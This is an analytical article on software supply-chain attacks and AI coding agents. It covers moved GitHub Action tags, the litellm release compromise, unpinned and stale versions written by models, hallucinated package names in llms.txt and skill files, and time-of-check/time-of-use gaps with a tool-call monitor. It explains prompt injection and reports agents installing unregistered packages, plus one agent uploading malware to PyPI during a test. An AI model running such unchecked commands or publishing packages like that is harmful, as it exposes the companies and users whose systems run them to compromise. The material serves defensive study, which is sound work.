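A signed record would not have exposed an attack of this kind. In *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), GitHub promises users proof of where and how each package was built. A package published through the flaw would have carried a valid proof that correctly named the attacker's repository. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) describes harmful npm packages that passed all such checks. The system trusted a build file with a certain name on any branch of the repository, and the signed record correctly listed a throwaway branch that nobody looked at. The proof helps only users who compare it with the repository and branch the package should come from.

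Agents may spread the consequences of flaws like the one in npm faster, although AI did not cause that flaw. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. The article also gives a rate of two to three installations a day for a developer's computer, or at most about 90 a month. The figures agree only if that rate applies to each of the five or so agents on the machine. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents do use such packages, but not that anyone had tampered with that one.

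### Moved tags: tj-actions/changed-files

In March 2025 an attacker changed the code behind the version labels of the plugin `tj-actions/changed-files` but left every name the same. The plugin lists the files that a proposed change affects so that a build can skip irrelevant tests. More than 23,000 repositories used it.

According to CVE-2025-30066, the public vulnerability entry for the incident, the attacker pointed the tags v1 to v45.0.7 at a single malicious commit on 14 and 15 March. The new code collected passwords and keys from the build machine and wrote them to the build's log. Anyone can read the logs of a public repository, so the attacker did not need to send the secrets anywhere.

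A build file that specified version 35 on 13 March ran different code two days later, although it still specified version 35. Staying on an old release gave no protection, because the attacker had moved the old tags as well as the new ones. A careful review of the plugin before 14 March would not have helped either. In the notation above, Nₜ gave the correct repository, under its rightful owner, throughout, and only Lₜ changed.

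Projects that named the plugin by its full commit hash kept running the old code, unless they updated the hash during the attack, by hand or with an automatic update tool, and so recorded the malicious commit. Seven months later, GitHub introduced tag locks, which would have stopped the attacker from moving the tags of a locked release, but only a plugin's maintainer can turn them on.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned at the same time about a second plugin, `reviewdog/action-setup`. For about two hours on 11 March, its v1 tag delivered an attacker's code, and investigators believe this gave the attacker the access needed for the larger incident. A hash in a project's build file fixes only the plugin that the file calls directly. If that plugin calls another by tag, the other can still change.

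Users also need to check that the hash comes from the plugin's own repository, as GitHub's security guide advises. GitHub stores a repository together with its forks, so a line that names the original repository can load a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork. The check matters more when a model or an unknown contributor supplied the line, because a reader can't tell from a 40-character hash what code it refers to.

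## Unpinned versions and the cost of pinning

The attacker in the `tj-actions/changed-files` case had to move old version labels. Someone who steals a package owner's password usually only has to publish a new release, because many projects are set to install the newest one.

A *package manager*, such as pip or npm, reads a project's list of packages and chooses one release of each. Write V(t) for the set of versions on the registry at time t, and S for the set that a line in the list allows. By default, and if no other package in the project objects, the package manager installs the highest version that is in both sets:

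max(S ∩ V(t)).

The set of versions a dependency line allows changes only when somebody edits the file, but the set of published versions grows with every release. If the line allows versions that don't exist yet, whoever publishes the next one decides what it installs.

### One line written five ways

Suppose version 2.3.0 of SomePackage is current on Monday, and a thief publishes a malicious 2.4.0 on Tuesday. The last column shows a rarer attack, in which the thief instead adds a malicious file to the existing version 2.3.0.

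| The line allows | Monday | Tuesday, after the bad 2.4.0 | Bad file added under 2.3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any version: `SomePackage` | 2.3.0 | Malicious 2.4.0 | May install the bad file |
| A range: `SomePackage>=2.0,<3` | 2.3.0 | Malicious 2.4.0 | May install the bad file |
| `latest` | 2.3.0 | Malicious 2.4.0 | May install the bad file |
| One version: `SomePackage==2.3.0` | 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 | May install the bad file |
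| One version and its content hash | 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 | Installation stops |

By default, npm writes a version range: after an ordinary install command, the project's dependency list contains `^2.3.0`, which means 2.3.0 or any later version below 3. The upper limit protects only against an honest owner's next major redesign, because someone who steals control of the package will pick a version number within the range.

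On npm, `latest` is a label that normally points to the newest release. In container files, which describe a ready-made system image for running a program, `latest` is a tag that can be moved to a different image, and Docker uses it if the file gives no tag. To pin an image, the file has to give its digest, a hash of its contents.

The attack in the last column has become harder. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than fourteen days old, according to Nesbitt's roundup *package manager trends* (2026). This rule probably wouldn't have prevented the takeover that CERT.at described, because the original project was gone and the stranger's release was therefore new.

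If a package is already installed, pip keeps the installed release when it reads an unpinned line, unless the user asks for an upgrade. The danger is greatest on build servers and in containers, which often start empty and install everything again.

### Packages that nobody listed

Most packages depend on other packages, and each lists the versions it allows. A project may pin AgentTool (another placeholder) to version 1.0, while AgentTool 1.0 allows any version of SomePackage. A fresh install on Tuesday then still brings in the malicious SomePackage 2.4.0, even though the project's own list contains only an exact version.

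A *lockfile* solves this for a project's own builds. The package manager resolves all direct and indirect dependencies once and records the exact version of each, usually with a content hash. Later installs use those versions instead of choosing again. The file can run to hundreds of lines even for two packages, so people rarely read it in review. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that `pip freeze` output only looks like a lockfile, because it records versions without hashes.

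Lockfiles have two limits. If someone creates or updates a lockfile while a malicious release is available, it can record that release along with its correct hash. And a library's lockfile protects the people who develop the library but not the people who install it, whose package managers ignore the lockfile and choose from the versions that the library's published requirements allow.

### The litellm releases of 24 March 2026

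The Python package litellm gives programs one interface to many companies' language models and is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026 an attacker with stolen credentials published two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which sent passwords and keys to the attacker. The malicious code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, including during installation, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. The code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded litellm's proxy server.

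Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch gives 46 (10:39 to 11:25 UTC), and PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI runs the registry and its timeline puts the first user report 79 minutes after the upload, when the releases were already gone according to the other accounts. Anyone searching old build logs should use an even longer window, because LiteLLM tells users to check everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00.

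The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 in the full period. At litellm's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 152 minutes would bring some 258,000 installs, so about 46 per cent of them fetched a malicious release. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of all litellm installs are unpinned. (A download is not the same as a victim, since one build server may install a package many times a day.)

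FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list litellm as a dependency:

| What the package allowed | Packages | Allowed the bad releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| A range that stopped earlier | 74 | No |
| One safe version | 209 | No |

So 88 per cent of these packages would have passed the malware on to anyone who installed them fresh during the attack. Many of those people would not have known they used litellm. People who had a lockfile from before the attack, or who had an older release and did not upgrade, were safe. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were also safe, because the company pins the packages in it.

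The company had not pinned everything in its own build system. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the theft to Trivy, a security scanner that the build system fetched without a fixed version. They believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials for publishing releases during a scan. LiteLLM has since pinned its GitHub Actions plugins and plans to wait before adopting new package versions.

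### Old versions from memory

Pinning an exact version blocks the next bad release, but also the next security fix. In the notation above, a line is *stale* if max(S ∩ V(t)) is lower than max V(t), so it can't install the newest release. A pin to the newest version becomes stale as soon as the owner publishes a newer one. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, cite earlier work in which systems with outdated packages were four times as likely to have security issues. Neglected systems probably have other faults too, so the old packages may not explain the whole difference.

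A model that writes version numbers from memory often gives one that is already out of date. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow. The models gave versions for 6 to 59 per cent of the packages when asked for a requirements file, and for 27 to 95 per cent when asked for the version in a comment beside each import. GPT-5.4 went from 6 to 95 per cent, so the format of the answer matters far more than any general tendency the model has to pin versions.

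For the typical model, half of the versions in the comments had come out more than a year before its training data ended. The median lag ranged from 9 to 31 months across models, probably because older releases appear in many more tutorials and project files than recent ones. Different models also often gave the same version. For the popular package `requests`, 75 per cent of the versions given were 2.31.0. In about a tenth of all package mentions, the version had never existed, but as with invented plugin versions, an outsider can't supply the missing one.

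With versions in comments, 37 to 56 per cent of the tasks included at least one release with a known security flaw. These figures overstate the rate in ordinary code because the researchers chose only packages that had ever had a recorded flaw, and treated any package without a version as the latest release of February 2026. Django 6.0.1 is among the most common vulnerable entries for all ten models, although it came out after most of their training data ended, so its frequency must largely result from the rule for packages without a version.

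Comparing the two formats gives better evidence. For all ten models, more tasks had a known flaw in the format where the model gave more versions. With GPT-5.4, 28 per cent of tasks had a known flaw when it wrote a requirements file and 46 per cent when it used comments. Qwen3-30B was the only model that gave more versions in the requirements file, and its share was higher there too, at 44 per cent against 37. Leaving the version out therefore avoids many old flaws, but it means accepting whatever later releases contain.

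Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws hardly helped. The share of affected tasks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose by more than four points. When Wang and colleagues put a checked version of each package in the prompt, the share fell to between 11 and 28 per cent.

### Agents that look versions up

Coding agents can look up a package's current version in the registry, and doing so makes a large difference. Sharma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as coding agents on 60 tasks, three times per task. Each task described a feature without mentioning any package. Opus wrote a stale version in 29 per cent of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39 per cent.

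These averages combine very different results across ecosystems. Both agents wrote stale versions in every GitHub Actions run but in none of the npm or PyPI runs, where they mostly used install commands that fetch the current release. GitHub Actions has no install command, so the agents typed labels from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the current release was v7.0.1. Such labels are out of date and can also be moved to point to different code. Without the GitHub Actions runs, the stale share falls to about 10 per cent for Opus and 22 per cent for DeepSeek.

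For Java packages, Opus consulted the registry in 24 of 30 runs and wrote a stale version in 6, while DeepSeek consulted it in 14 and wrote a stale version in 19. An agent may still choose an old version after a lookup, as in one run where DeepSeek found the newest release of a database package but chose a much older one "for predictability". The npm result of zero is weak evidence because it rests on nine runs for Opus and eight for DeepSeek. Sharma and colleagues also count an open-ended range as up to date, so a result of zero doesn't mean that the agents pinned anything.

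*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that agents working on real projects gave a version for 75 per cent of the packages they added, compared with about 9 per cent of package discussions in earlier research on chat models. The share was 82.5 per cent for Python and 46.9 per cent for C#. But the count includes ranges such as `>=1.0`, which would have allowed the bad litellm releases.

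*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to packages in popular GitHub projects. When adding or updating a package, agents chose a version with an already published flaw 2.46 per cent of the time, compared with 1.64 per cent for people. A fixed version was available in 87 per cent of the cases where agents chose a flawed version. Over all changes, agents introduced 98 more vulnerable packages than they fixed, whereas people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. This last comparison is the least reliable because Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and people may have been given more of the jobs meant to fix a flaw.

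The files that configure coding agents have the same weakness. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the configuration often contains a command that downloads and runs a package. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, found a package without a fixed version in 24.5 per cent of the 1,063 agent setups that had MCP configuration. The setups came from public projects that advertise agent tools, so the rate elsewhere may differ, and the study doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote each line. Even without a fixed version, a new release can arrive late if the computer has stored an older copy. There seem to be no measurements of AI-written container files.

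### Waiting periods

YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, stops an agent from writing a stale version and gives it the current one. It worked in 39 of 42 cases for Opus and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek. But the current version can be malicious. If an agent had written `litellm==1.82.6` at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, YUL's rule would have rejected that safe version and recommended 1.82.8, which the attacker had published.

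A *waiting period*, or cooldown, has the opposite effect. The package manager ignores any release younger than d days and installs

max{v ∈ S ∩ V(t) : age of v at t ≥ d}.

With d = 3, neither bad litellm release could have been installed this way, because PyPI removed both within three hours. Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. A seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. It would also block a package newly registered under an invented name, but only for the first seven days.

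The same article, updated to autumn 2026, lists the support in each tool:

| Language | Waiting period available | Missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun, Deno | |
| Python | pip, uv, Poetry, Mamba | conda |
| Ruby | Bundler | Standalone `gem` commands, in a test version only |
| Elixir | Hex | |
| Rust | | Cargo, in an experimental version only |
| Go, PHP, Dart, .NET | | Under discussion |
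| Java, Swift | | No discussion found for Maven, Gradle or Swift's package manager |

Most of these tools leave users to choose a waiting period themselves. But mcollina notes in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* that pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11, and Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since August 2026. An old copy of a tool may silently ignore the setting. *package manager trends* mentions an attack in which pnpm did this. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error for settings they don't recognise.

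Sharma and colleagues object that waiting keeps projects on vulnerable versions for longer. For ordinary updates the added delay is small. GPT-5.4's typical remembered version was already about 16 months old when the model's training data ended, and waiting three more days adds less than one per cent to that. The delay matters more for an urgent fix, because attackers can study the fix as soon as it is public. Dependabot, Renovate and Hex therefore skip the wait when somebody has published a warning about the version in use. A fix released without a public warning still has to wait.

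If everyone waits before installing new releases, a bad release may also take longer to find. FutureSearch, a user of litellm, was the first to report the attack to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The attack became visible because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer was overwhelmed. PyPI received 13 reports from users. If all those users had been waiting three days, nobody would have had a crashing computer to investigate on 24 March. The durations in Woodruff's review also come from a time when few people waited, so they may understate how long a bad release would survive if everyone did.

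But detection doesn't depend only on victims, because security companies examine new releases without installing them in real projects, and npm scans them before publication. When the same campaign reached another PyPI package, telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload. People also wait for different lengths of time, and many don't wait at all, so some will still install a bad release early. Waiting is a sensible default as long as somebody pays for the scanning. Waiting protects less against an attacker who publishes clean code first, like the one JFrog observed, or who keeps the harmful part on an outside server.

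### Model names are references too

A program that uses a language model usually names the model in a configuration file, but an unpinned name does not fix the version. The DeepSeek label in Churilov's study is uncertain because the study used such a name, `deepseek-chat`, an alias for whichever version the company currently serves. The alias nominally meant V3.2, but the service returned the identifier `deepseek-v4-flash`. The request had stayed the same, and Churilov could not establish whether the model had changed during the run or shortly afterwards.

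DeepSeek's public service offered no way to pin the version. Two of the other models in the study had dated identifiers, `gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17` and `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`, which work like exact version numbers. Users still have to trust the provider to keep the same model behind the name, because they can't compute the hash of a file on the provider's server. With an open model, a team can download its files, record their hashes and run it on its own hardware.

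When a provider points a model alias to a new model, the change doesn't normally run a stranger's code, so it is a milder problem than a bad package. But a team's earlier test results, such as how often the old model invented package names or whether it looked up versions, may not hold for the new one. Using a dated model identifier avoids this silent change until the provider retires that model. The team must then choose another and test again.

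## Documentation and skill files that agents follow

A coding agent that reads a setup guide can run the install commands that a person used to have to type. An out-of-date line in the guide can now have much the same effect as one in a configuration file, such as a dependency list that a package manager acts on whenever it builds the project.

Once a stranger registers a missing package listed in a guide, the guide's install command works for both people and agents. A person could notice that the package is only a week old, but many wouldn't look. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a database library's documentation in July 2025 and finding that one of its commands referred to a nonexistent package. The command used `npx`, an npm tool that downloads a package if necessary and runs it immediately. It prompts for confirmation first, but Eriksen notes that the prompt doesn't show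 whether the package is legitimate, and admits that he would have pressed "y".

Agents therefore mostly add occasions for a careless check, rather than replacing a careful human one. The expected number of installations is N × q, where N is the number of times a person or an agent reads the line after a stranger has claimed the name, and q is the share of those readings that lead to an installation. Agents raise N because they consult documentation again for each new task, and they probably raise q because running commands is part of their job.

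### Summaries for AI readers

Some websites now publish documentation specifically for agents. Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, proposed a short text file called llms.txt, with a title, a summary and links to a site's most useful pages. Ordinary web pages also contain menus and advertisements, which take a model time and money to read. A longer companion file, llms-full.txt, holds the full text of the linked pages (ai.rud.is, 2026), so install commands are more likely to appear there. In his August 2026 revision, Howard says that llms.txt is used most heavily for software documentation, where coding agents follow the links to learn how a library works.

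The non-profit web archive Common Crawl requested these files from a large sample of sites in July 2026 and received 584,107 that were not empty. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that software had filled in a template for 68.27 per cent of them. The post attributes these to "a plugin", but they come from several companies' products. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, the full report, gives the breakdown:

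| Producer | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Website builders, almost entirely Wix | 41.35% |
| Search-optimisation plugins | 21.59% |
| Services that advertise unused domains for sale | 2.52% |
| Documentation platforms | 0.47% |
| Other identified software | 0.24% |
| Not identified, including files that people wrote | 33.83% |

Template software, which is not a language model, usually copies titles and links from the site into a fixed layout. Common Crawl found clear traces of a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT's citation marks or an unfilled placeholder for the company's name, in only 1.43 per cent of the files. More than half of those files came from a single WordPress plugin, which probably copied page descriptions that the site's owner had pasted from an assistant. The true share of AI-written text could be much higher, since this count misses AI-written text without such traces.

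Most of these files describe ordinary businesses and contain nothing to install. Common Crawl cites a study by the marketing company Ahrefs in which nobody had requested 97 per cent of the files. The danger therefore lies mainly in the small share that document software. A platform that generates the file automatically will also copy any dead command from its source pages.

A summary can also stop matching what it describes. One company's llms.txt listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked "as of June 2026". Common Crawl checked the site's actual access rules on 17 August and found that they allowed the crawler.

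### Dead references on 120 sites

By early September 2026, several news outlets had reported a test of whether agents act on dead references in these files. Schneier (2026) quotes the main figures in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files. 120 of these files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

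That is 1.9 per cent of the domains. Some domains may have had no such file. If no site had more than one of each kind, at least 4,133 sites had a file, and at most 2.9 per cent of those sites were affected. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, which names the startup as Pandex, reports 237 faulty references, or about two per affected site. It also gives the number of files as 8,565, which is probably a mistake, since TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives the same figure as Schneier.

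The packages belonged to six registries, including PyPI and npm. Some of the domains had expired, and others were abandoned subdomains on hosting platforms. These platforms give each customer a subdomain of the platform's own domain, and when a customer deletes a project, another customer may be able to claim its subdomain. The platform's domain stays registered, so checking its registration doesn't reveal that a subdomain has been abandoned.

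The researchers registered a handful of the free names and published packages containing a beacon, harmless code that contacted their server when it ran. According to Tom's Hardware, the first contact came after four minutes. Within an hour the beacon had run at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more contacts followed from other Fortune 500 companies and from startups. Tom's Hardware also reports that the researchers found one case in which somebody had already used the same method to deliver real malware.

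The beacon also recorded the chain of programs that had launched each installation. These chains included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. None of the three companies had replied to requests for comment when the report that Schneier quotes appeared.

The chains are the most valuable part of the evidence. A download or even a beacon proves little alone, because security companies routinely install new packages to examine them. In a separate incident described by Sophos, an AI agent in a security test uploaded malware to the real PyPI under the name of a missing package, and one of the 15 outside systems that downloaded it was a security company's scanner. A scanner is a much less likely explanation when the chain includes a coding agent.

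But a chain shows only which program ran the command, not where the package name came from. An agent could have read the same command in the vendor's ordinary documentation or produced it from memory. The test is therefore good evidence that agents inside large companies install packages under names like these, but weaker evidence that they got the names from llms.txt each time.

It also doesn't establish how often agents install such packages. The few dozen contacts reflect N × q, the number of agents that read the commands times the share that ran them, and both factors are unknown. Perhaps 50 agents read the commands and nearly all ran them, or 5,000 read them and fewer than one in a hundred ran them. The closest measurement of q is Spira and colleagues' test of whether assistants follow instructions in a planted repository, but that was a different task.

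The study also doesn't establish how many of the 120 files an AI system wrote. TechRadar lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and invention by a model as possible causes. Renaming a package can leave a dead command in a file whether a person or an AI wrote the file. The sites belonged to large companies with a lot of software to document, so the 1.9 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to websites in general.

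### The difference from prompt injection

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model does something its user didn't ask for. Alon Hertz, one of the Pandex researchers, contrasts this with a dead reference, in remarks that a reader quotes below Schneier's post. With a dead reference, the instruction may be harmless, written in good faith, and part of the company's own documentation. It becomes dangerous when somebody else claims the package or domain it refers to.

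Prompt injection and documentation that has become unsafe are both problems because agents act on text they have only been given to read. But defences against prompt injection look for hostile or out-of-place instructions, and users want a setup guide to include instructions like "install this package". A filter that removed such lines would make the guide useless.

Monitoring an llms.txt file for changes is worthwhile because it could detect a malicious command inserted by an intruder. It would not detect a stranger registering a name already in the file, because the file would not change. webhosting.today (2026) audited 110 llms.txt files from the hosting industry and found none with a control that would detect an edit.

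Common Crawl also searched its files for prompt injections. Ten matched its patterns for the most serious kind, but when staff read them, only four were real injections, placed there deliberately as jokes, protests or a labelled test. Four in 584,107 is a far lower rate than 120 in 6,214 domains, though the comparison is rough because Common Crawl looked only for certain phrases and its sample contained far less software documentation. Even so, honest mistakes are probably much more common than deliberate injections in these files at present.

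The two problems can also combine. If the domain in an old link lapses, someone else can register it and publish hostile instructions there. An agent that follows the link then encounters a real prompt injection, although the document with the link contains none.

### Skill files

Skill files exist to direct an agent's work. *GitSkills* (2026) describes a skill as a folder that contains plain-language instructions in a file named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference material. *@skills* (2026) explains that installing a skill copies the folder to the agent's computer and adds a one-line description to the text the agent always sees. The agent opens the rest only when it judges that the description fits the task. A command in the file can therefore go unread for months after installation, and the first to read it may be an agent in the middle of a task.

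*GitSkills* collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, but only 1,877,981 of the texts were distinct, so about half of the files are exact copies of another. There are marketplaces for skills but no central registry that everyone relies on, and developers mostly share skills by copying folders. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) adds that skills circulate without version numbers or a list of the packages they need. A package owner can release a corrected version that users' tools will find, but someone who corrects a skill has no comparable way to reach the people who copied it. *@skills* mentions a convention by which websites can publish skills with content hashes, but few use it, and a hash can only show that a file is unchanged, so it would not reveal a mistake in the original.

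Language models write many of these files. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable* (2026) examined about 138,000 of them and found explicit marks of AI generation in at least 14.4 per cent. As with llms.txt, the true share must be higher, because many generated files are unmarked.

Later maintenance does not reliably remove mistakes either. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, found that more than 99 per cent of skill files broke at least one piece of published writing advice, and that these faults rarely disappeared as the files changed. Most of the faults concern style or structure rather than security, so the figure does not measure danger, but a wrong command could persist in the same way. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that skill authors actively revise their skills, mostly to refine or complete them, but pay little attention to verification and security.

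*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covered all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace where Spira and colleagues found that an assistant often asked for identifiers nobody had registered. Risky install instructions were mostly in the documentation, which automatic scans of the skills' installers don't cover. The study also ran skills in a test environment and found that counts of suspicious features didn't reliably show what an attacker could exploit. For example, attackers could rarely reach known flaws in the packages that skills used. A large count of risky lines is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many victims there are.

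A vendor's documentation can become a skill file as well. Pkg Stats' *llmstxt-cli* describes a tool that downloads llms.txt files from a directory of more than 650 such files and stores them as skills for over 30 coding agents. If the vendor later corrects a command on its website, the old command stays in the local copy until somebody refreshes that copy.

### react-codeshift

The package name react-codeshift is the best-documented case of an invented name in skill files. An Aikido researcher registered it on npm before any attacker did. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name to a single change on 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills to a public repository. A language model had written the skills, apparently without human review. At least two contained `npx` commands for react-codeshift that were meant to update old code for React, a library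 for building web pages.

The invented name combines the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Facebook's jscodeshift rewrites JavaScript code automatically, and react-codemod is a set of such rewrites for React. The commands also included file paths that followed the pattern of real ones, so a reader who knew the real tools might have found the commands more convincing. Aikido says in a later article that it can only guess how this happened, but that somebody probably asked a model for a set of skills and the model invented the packages it needed.

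By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 89 days after the change, 237 repositories contained it. About 100 were forks that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and a few people had moved it to other folders. Somebody had translated the skill into Japanese and kept the command intact. Another copy replaced `npx` with the equivalent command from a different package manager but left the mistake on the same line, though that edit may well have been automatic.

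Eriksen published an empty package, which was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 times on the following days. In his experience, an unused package gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from registry mirrors and security scanners, and none afterwards. He concludes that the 12 later downloads came from agents following the skills.

This is a reasonable inference, but download counts don't identify who is downloading. A few people could have typed the command, or a slow scanner could have produced some of the 12. The Pandex beacon recorded the programs involved and is much better evidence that agents run commands of this kind. Eriksen did establish that a name from one model's output reached 237 repositories while nobody owned it, and that somebody or something kept requesting the package, which was always harmless, after he claimed it.

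### How copying makes an error look established

A developer who doubted the name in January could have searched for it on GitHub and found more than 200 files containing it. These all came from the same source, so together they were no better evidence for the name than the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a command written by a model names a nonexistent package one time in 20. If three authors had arrived at the command independently, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 8,000, but for 237 files that copy one author it is still 1 in 20.

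Forks inflate the count further, since the owner of a fork may never have opened the skill. Even separate authors may not be independent if they use language models, because different models can make the same mistake. Churilov's five models, for example, had 104 invented package names in common.

Once someone registers the package name, looking it up no longer fails, so the last remaining warning disappears. After 14 January the package existed, had downloads and appeared in many projects, which people commonly treat as signs of legitimacy. If the new owner had been an attacker, the mirrors and scanners that fetch every new package would have supplied the first 74 downloads without any effort from the attacker.

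The invented name seems to be gone from one of the two skills in which it first appeared. skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026) carries a 7 March audit of that skill by the security company Snyk, and the commands the audit describes call jscodeshift and another tool instead. A fork made in November keeps the old line unless its owner brings in the change. Snyk still gave the skill a medium-risk warning because its commands fetch scripts from links when they run. The skill therefore now depends on content that can change.

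Eriksen observed only copying between repositories and downloads from npm, and neither shows that any model learned the name from these files. Companies do train models on public code, so the copies could plausibly enter the training data of later models, which might then suggest the name more often and so create more copies. But companies also often remove duplicate text before training, which would discard most of the exact copies, though perhaps not the translation or the edited versions.

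The command could also plausibly spread by a shorter route that doesn't involve model training. An agent searching the web for a way to update React code could find one of the 237 repositories and put the command into a new project. But Eriksen reports that almost all the spread came from direct forks, which people can make without an agent.

Researchers could test the training conjecture by giving the same requests to models whose training data ended before and after October 2025, and comparing how often each produced the name. react-codeshift would now be a poor choice for such a test, because articles about the case have put the name into many more documents. Most of these are warnings, and a model trained on them might produce the name less often as a result.

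## Changes between check and use within one agent task

What an agent has read can go out of date within seconds, during a single task. The agent reads a file or web page with one tool call and acts on it with a later one. In between, a colleague, a website or another agent may change what it read. This is the same flaw as the classic file race, but the gap is much longer because a language model has to run between the two steps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, found only two papers devoted to the problem.

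### The 66 tasks of TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) carried out the first dedicated study, *Mind the Gap*. Their test set, TOCTOU-Bench, adapts AgentDojo, an existing collection of office tasks in four simulated settings: banking, travel, the messaging service Slack, and a workspace with email, calendar and files. They started with 97 tasks and removed those about prompt injection and those that need only one tool call, since a gap between check and use requires at least two. This left 66 tasks, such as finding the channel where a colleague asked about a coffee mug and replying there.

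Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong read these sequences and labelled a task vulnerable if an early call reads the state of something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. By this definition, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. The definition is broad, because most useful office work involves reading something and then acting on it. The study did not measure how often a change between the two calls would have led the agent to do something harmful.

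The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When it planned the tasks itself, 55 of its 66 plans were vulnerable.

### Three countermeasures

In *prompt rewriting*, a language model that has a list of the available tools rewords the user's request before the agent starts, so that the check happens at the moment of action. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. Rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong think the requests were too explicit to leave much room for a different plan. The available tools probably matter too, since an agent with separate tools for reading and writing can't combine the two steps, however the request is worded.

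*State integrity monitoring* has two stages. First, GPT-4o checks every ordered pair of tools for cases where the first could read something that the second then changes. Then, while the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would complete one of these risky pairs and alerts the user. Despite its name, the monitor tracks only the order of calls and not the state itself, so it can't detect whether anything has changed.

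The monitor detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14 per cent of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. The higher figure appears in the paper's abstract as "detection accuracy", but it is the share of vulnerable cases found. The monitor scored 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the planned ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It judged pairs of tools by their descriptions alone, whereas the researchers had also considered the request and the plan.

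*Tool fusing* replaces a risky pair of tools with one tool that performs both steps, so the model doesn't run between them. In the Slack tasks, this shortened the average gap between the steps from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three countermeasures in use, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The starting figure of 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66 (83 per cent). However, 12 per cent of 66 runs is about eight, and a monitor that detects 14 per cent of 55 vulnerable plans would also report about eight. The combined result therefore probably counts only the cases the monitor detected, and the true share of vulnerable runs may have remained far higher.

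A shorter gap also doesn't guarantee that the agent acts on current information. In one published log, the agent reads a colleague's blog, writes a list of employees' hobbies and prepares to post it on the company's website. The monitor replaces the last step with a fused tool that fetches a page and posts. But the agent had already written the list from its first reading, and the log contains no comparison of the two readings.

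### Applying a configuration file

Suppose an agent must load a web server's configuration file if the file limits uploads to 10 megabytes or less. The agent reads the file, finds a limit of 10 megabytes and spends eight seconds deciding what to do. Five seconds in, a colleague changes the limit to 100 for an experiment and saves the file. The agent then calls a second tool, which loads the file by name, so the server now accepts uploads of up to 100 megabytes while the agent reports a limit of 10.

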